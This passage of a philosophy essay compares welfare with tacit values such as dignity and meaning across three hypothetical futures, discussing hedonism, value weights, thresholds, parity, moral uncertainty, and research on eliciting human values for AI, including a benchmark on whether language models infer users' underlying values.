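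We can't always apply the test by looking for a particular person who gains or loses. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large social changes affect who meets whom and therefore which children are born. After a few generations, the managed society and the self-governing one would contain different people. Nobody born in the managed society would be worse off because of the change, since she would not exist without it. Welfarists therefore usually compare how much welfare each society contains.

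Their simplest theory of welfare is hedonism. Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, defends the view that we should always produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. He accepts that respect, equality and freedom then matter only as typical causes of pleasure and pain. On this view, if people in the two societies feel equally good, the woman who prefers self-government has no case.

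### A universe of pure pleasure

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* considers what hedonism would imply if computers could produce experiences. Today, anyone who wants more pleasure in the world has to improve the lives of people or animals. With computers, one could create a mind that forever relives a single moment, such as when a man's girlfriend agrees to marry him, without simulating the rest of their relationship. Simulating company might also waste computation, since a hundred people who can all meet form 4,950 pairs who may need to keep track of each other. The pleasure that takes the least computation might be the bliss of a butterfly sipping nectar.

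Suppose a whole human life contains 100 times as much pleasure as one butterfly moment, but takes 1,000 times as much computing power to simulate. The same computers would then produce ten times as much pleasure by simulating butterflies. A hedonist who wants the greatest total should fill the universe with simulated butterflies and leave no room for people, even happy ones.

A mind may be unable to feel pleasure without something like a human life, perhaps because pleasure requires consciousness and consciousness requires such a life. But anyone relieved by this apparently cares about something besides pleasure. The essay compares them to someone who believes that only GDP matters and insists that GDP will always track welfare. If that person would stop wanting more GDP once it no longer tracked welfare, then GDP was never what fundamentally mattered to them.

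Some hedonists would accept the butterfly universe. They can say that pleasure is also what makes human lives good, and that only vanity makes us want it to come in human form. Nobody in the butterfly universe is lonely or bored. We may find it bleak because we imagine ourselves visiting it, although nobody does. Rosenqvist argues that people who object to utilitarianism often imagine the wrong case without realising it, and this could be an example.

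That may explain part of our reaction. But even without a visitor, nobody in that universe loves anyone or has ever learned anything, so an opponent of hedonism can say clearly what is missing. She can't prove that love is good in itself any more than the hedonist can prove that pleasure is.

Her explanation is that pleasure was only ever a proxy for good lives, and was reliable only while everything that could feel pleasure had a life. The hedonist may reply that friendship and knowledge were proxies for pleasure. Both accounts fit a world where pleasure and the other parts of a good life usually occur together, so we have to consider cases where they don't. The experience machine is one, but the butterfly universe is harder for the hedonist because it lacks friendship and achievement as well as contact with reality.

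A welfarist can avoid the butterflies by giving up hedonism, which Mulgan regards as a move within utilitarianism. Defining welfare as getting what one wants doesn't help much, because computers could also create countless simple minds that each want one thing and have it. A welfarist could instead hold that certain goods make a life better in themselves, such as friendship and achievement, which butterflies lack. Someone who maximised these goods might still look for the simplest minds that count as friends, so the theory would also have to explain what makes a friendship deep.

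In an article for The New Republic (2001), Kass wrote that the people of *Brave New World* are so dehumanised that they don't even recognise what they have lost. A hedonist would have to say that contented people have lost nothing. On the richer theory, they can be worse off without knowing it, and so can the citizens of the managed society if running their own affairs is part of a good life. But the richer theory also makes the second test easier to pass, because anyone can claim that a favourite value is good for people whatever they feel, as a segregationist could have claimed about racial purity.

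### What such a value may still claim

The second test is still the stronger one, provided that welfare includes more than pleasure. Failing to explain a value proves little, because every explanation ends somewhere, and the hedonist's ends with pleasure. A value that makes nobody's life better faces a much more serious objection, especially if it burdens other people. Someone who claims an unfelt benefit should at least be able to point to what people can do or share because of it. Self-government meets this standard because it lets citizens argue, decide and correct their mistakes together, whereas the bans on mixed marriage only took possibilities away.

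People who hold a value that fails only the first test can reasonably ask for a hearing and, if the change would be permanent, for time to work out what troubles them. They can't demand that other people act on a feeling those people don't share.

A value that fails the second test may also have a claim to count. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist, even though nobody would benefit. Someone who agrees could ask her neighbours to spare an ancient forest that nobody will ever visit if they would give up little by sparing it, but she would need a much better argument to ask them to go without a hospital.

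## Ways to give tacit values weight in decisions about the future

Someone may agree that dignity and meaning should count when a country chooses its future, but not know how much weight to give them. The methods for deciding this often give different answers, as an invented example illustrates.

A country can choose among three futures. In the improved present, people keep today's institutions but have better medicine and less poverty. In managed comfort, kind administrators and their machines run everything. In gradual change, people adopt the same technologies one at a time, vote on each, and keep some of the work for themselves. Each future in the table has a score for welfare (health, income and happiness) and separate scores out of 10 for dignity and meaning. Dignity as a status has no degrees, so the dignity score measures how well a society respects that status and how much room it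 leaves for dignity as a quality.

| Future | Welfare | Dignity | Meaning | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 4 | Total if w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved present | 60 | 8 | 8 | 76 | 124 | 156 |
| Managed comfort | 100 | 2 | 3 | 105 | 120 | 130 |
| Gradual change | 80 | 6 | 6 | 92 | 128 | 152 |

### Weights

The totals count each point of dignity or meaning as w points of welfare. Gradual change has 20 points less welfare than managed comfort but 7 points more dignity and meaning combined, so its total is higher once w exceeds 20/7, or about 2.9. The improved present has 20 points less welfare than gradual change but 4 points more dignity and meaning combined, so it has the highest total only if w exceeds 5.

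As with break-even analysis, nobody needs an exact figure, because two people who set w at 3 and 4.5 can still vote for the same future.

The danger is that the totals look more precise than they are. If a commission settles on w = 4, gradual change scores 128 and the improved present 124. The two would have tied if the commission had given gradual change 5 for dignity instead of 6, and nobody can measure the dignity of a society that doesn't exist yet to within a point. Using a single w also means treating dignity and meaning as equally important, and treating the loss of a point as equally serious for people who have plenty of either and people who have almost none.

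### Minimums and absolute constraints

Setting a minimum for a value gives special protection to people who have almost none of it. If the country insists on at least 5 for both dignity and meaning, it rejects managed comfort, and gradual change ranks first for any w below 5. The rule changes the choice only for people whose w is below 2.9, since everyone else already preferred another future.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two ways one value can outrank another, both from the philosopher James Griffin. In the stronger version, called trumping, any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of the other. In the weaker version, which he called discontinuity, enough of one value is worth more than any amount of the other. Setting a minimum level of dignity applies the weaker version, because reaching that level matters more than any amount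 of welfare, but above it people may trade one for the other.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, recommends something similar for economies in which machines do much of the intellectual work. Ruan says value in these economies should be "non-compensatory at critical thresholds", so that extra output can't make up for falling below a threshold. Ruan gives no formula and lists the thresholds among the things a society must settle before it measures anything.

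Rules of this kind can require huge losses for tiny gains. Suppose engineers improve managed comfort until it scores 1,000 for welfare, 4.9 for dignity and 5 for meaning. The country would have to reject it even if the only alternative scored 60 for welfare and 5 for both dignity and meaning. It would give up 940 points of welfare for a tenth of a point of dignity. A defender could allow exceptions for enormous losses, but would then have to say how large a loss must be to qualify, which again raises the question of how much dignity is worth.

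Risk also makes the minimum hard to apply. No future guarantees anyone's dignity, and even the improved present could slide into dictatorship, so a country that tolerated no risk of falling below the minimum would have to reject all three. If it tolerated a 5% risk instead, two independent reforms with a 4% risk each would both pass, although their combined risk is nearly 8%. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in 2006 for moral theories that contain absolute prohibitions. The country could apply the limit to all its reforms together, but then the first would use up most of the allowance, and the second would fail only because it came later.

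### When neither future is better

Perhaps no number for w is correct, because dignity and welfare are incommensurable. In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues that when we can compare two things, they may be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides the three that philosophers had usually assumed (better, worse or equally good). Her cases include the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving.

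The blog post *Parity of Value* (2007) uses Mozart and Michelangelo to argue that two things can be unequal even when neither is better. Neither man seems to be the greater creative genius. If they were exactly equal, a slightly more gifted Mozart would be greater than Michelangelo, yet he doesn't seem to be. So they aren't equal either. Likewise, a citizen who can't choose between gradual change and the improved present may still be unable to choose if the improved present gains one point of welfare.

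That could mean the two cannot be compared. Chang replies that we can compare Michelangelo with a hopeless composer, since Michelangelo is obviously greater. If the composer improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Mozart, no single step seems large enough to make the comparison impossible. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a single grain is a heap. "Comparable" may be vague in the same way as "heap".

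Parity doesn't determine which future the country should choose, because futures that are on a par can't be ranked against each other, but it may still rule some futures out. A citizen who can say only that w lies between 4 and 6 has reason to reject managed comfort, which ranks below gradual change at every value in that range, although she can't rank the other two futures. This range is only a rough substitute for parity, since Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value can't represent parity.

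A series of reasonable choices between options on a par can also leave a country worse off. It might give up an improved present with 61 points of welfare for gradual change, and later give up gradual change for an improved present with only 60. Neither step exchanges a better option for a worse one, but the country ends up one point below where it started. To avoid this, it has to keep track of the options it gave up and reject worse versions of them.

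### Uncertainty about the right moral theory

A minister may be unsure whether dignity matters in itself, as well as how much it matters. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that, where moral theories allow it, people should weight each theory's verdicts by how likely they think it is to be true. Suppose the minister is 60% confident that only welfare matters and 40% confident in a theory on which w is 6. Averaging the totals with those weights gives managed comfort 112, gradual change 109 and the improved present 98.

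This assumes that a point of welfare matters equally on both theories. If everything at stake matters three times as much on the second theory, gradual change comes out best, and if it matters ten times as much, the improved present does. The best option changes even though the minister's confidence and each theory's ranking of the futures stay the same. It is hard to say what could settle how many points on one theory equal a point on the other.

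The minister could give each theory a scale from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best. Gradual change then wins narrowly, with 0.64 against 0.60 for managed comfort. But if someone adds a ruined country, which scores zero on everything and which nobody would choose, both scales stretch to include it and managed comfort wins by 0.93 to 0.87. A theory like Kant's is even harder to handle, because it may forbid managed comfort without providing a measure of how bad it is. If she treats the prohibition as infinitely important, even 1% confidence in it will outweigh every other consideration.

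### Keeping options open

If the minister expects to learn more, she could put off the decision. Suppose she thinks w is equally likely to be 1 or 6. If she has to choose now, gradual change is best, with an average total of 122. But if she can wait until she knows w, she will choose managed comfort if w is 1, for a total of 105, and the improved present if w is 6, for a total of 156. The average is then 130.5. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice available option value, and here it is 8.5 points.

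In this calculation, waiting is better only if the delay does less than 8.5 points of harm. People may die during the delay of diseases that the new medicine would have cured. Some options may also disappear, for example because other countries adopt the technology first and set the terms for everyone else's use of it.

The minister must also have a realistic way of learning what w is. After twenty years, people may just have grown fonder of what they have, and judging by their values would raise the before-and-after problem again. Those who do well under present arrangements can always ask for another study. A delay is easier to justify if the government sets a deadline and says in advance what evidence would change its mind. It is also easier to justify when one option is hard to reverse, as managed comfort would be once people had forgotten how to govern themselves.

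### Asking people what they value

All these methods need information about what people value, which is hard to get when the values are tacit. Researchers can ask about indignity instead of dignity, for example whether a clerk insulted people or ignored their questions. In a study of 239 people in Kibera, a poor district of Nairobi, those who reported more disrespect also reported lower well-being, although unhappy people may notice more slights. But polite administrators would score well on such a survey, so it wouldn't explain why managed comfort gets only 2 for dignity in the table. Researchers would also have to ask whether people have a say.

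Deliberation gives citizens time to find words for what they care about and lets them borrow words from each other. In 2016 and 2017 Ireland convened 99 citizens, selected to reflect the population, to hear evidence about abortion over several weekends. Most favoured legalising it, and in 2018 voters repealed the constitutional ban by about two to one. This suggests that ordinary people can deliberate about a bitter conflict of values, though it doesn't show that they discovered values they couldn't have stated at the start.

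Online deliberation can involve more people, but may produce empty agreement. On the platform pol.is, participants submit statements and vote on one another's, and the organisers can pick out those with the broadest support. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) discusses a project that used pol.is to find principles for a chatbot. One resulting statement was that the AI "should always do the right thing", which people can vote for even if they disagree about almost everything.

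Klingefjord and colleagues, at the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked people what they pay attention to when they make choices that matter to them. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation. She cares about the opening hours only as a means, but the closeness is part of what she values. A daughter choosing a care home for her father could answer the same question without defining dignity. She might say that she looks at whether the staff speak to him directly and wait for him to answer.

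The researchers tested the method on 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A program based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider. If they replied with a slogan, it asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time when they had acted on it. It then summarised their answers on a "values card", which they could edit. In the end, 97% produced a card, including some who had begun with "Abortion is murder".

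GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the result a moral graph, and it had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that other arrows point to.

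About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the process scored higher on every measure of legitimacy than two pol.is exercises with similar samples. On the abortion question, the value that women with relevant experience mentioned most often rose to the top as more people took part, although nobody had labelled these women experts. That value fell slightly when the researchers only counted votes. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question.

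Feeling well represented is also weak evidence that a card is accurate, since people often recognise themselves in horoscopes. More seriously, the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may partly have been agreeing with GPT-4. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say the method may also work less well in very different cultures. The graph shows which value people think is wiser in a given situation, not how much welfare they would give up for it, so it can't supply w.

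Questions about attention may miss some tacit values. Like Polanyi's cyclist, a nurse whose manner puts patients at ease may be unable to say what she does. Watching her work, or asking her patients, might reveal more.

### Inferring values from choices

Watching what people choose doesn't reveal why they choose it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. They propose representing values together with the reasons behind them, but describe such approaches as still mostly theoretical.

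Language models increasingly act for people whose reasons they have to guess. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options. These all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that understood her reason would recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that noticed only the doctors' specialty would recommend another family doctor.

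The benchmark tests which of these a model does. The model first receives 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which each value is always paired with the same superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model must then predict the user's choice when the pairs are swapped, so that the assistant that avoids harm is informal and the one that promotes justice is formal.

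On average, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Showing them more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate rose to 33% when the researchers told the models to go by the underlying value. It fell to 25% when they asked the models to reason step by step, perhaps because the reasoning focused on surface features.

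These results don't prove that the models reasoned badly, because the surface feature in the examples predicted the user's choices just as well as the value did, and some people do choose by tone. The human participants were told which value the user held, so their results don't show how well people would infer it. The nine models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and current models may have a different rate. Still, a planner who used models like these to infer citizens' values from their past choices might give citizens more of what they had chosen, but without the value that had led them to choose it.

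In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that even if a system could reliably infer values from behaviour, putting them on a common scale would distort them in three ways. First, it would treat things that differ in kind as interchangeable, as if a close friend could be replaced by anyone who filled the same social role. Second, it would separate acts from the relationships that give them meaning. At Balinese cockfights, for example, men sometimes bet a large part of a year's income at even odds on a bird that is clearly outmatched. The bet is about loyalty and saving face, so it looks irrational to someone who counts only the money. Third, a common scale would fix in place values that are still developing.

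She also objects to treating values as quantities to maximise. Courage, for example, means responding well to real danger, not taking as many risks as possible. The same may be true of some kinds of dignity, since a person can be too composed.

Her criticism also applies to the three-futures table. A score of 6 for meaning could describe a society where everyone has some worthwhile work or one where half the people are devoted to their children and the rest are bored. But the country still has to choose, and its citizens will compare the futures with or without scores. The scores do less harm if officials publish the descriptions behind them and let people dispute both.

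Schmer-Galunder contrasts such thin measures with anthropological fieldwork, in which a researcher lives with people for one to three years. She admits that this is impractical for designing AI. Nobody can do fieldwork in a society that doesn't exist yet, but an anthropologist could spend a year in a place that already resembles part of managed comfort, such as a well-run care home, where the residents have kind staff, good meals and very little to decide.
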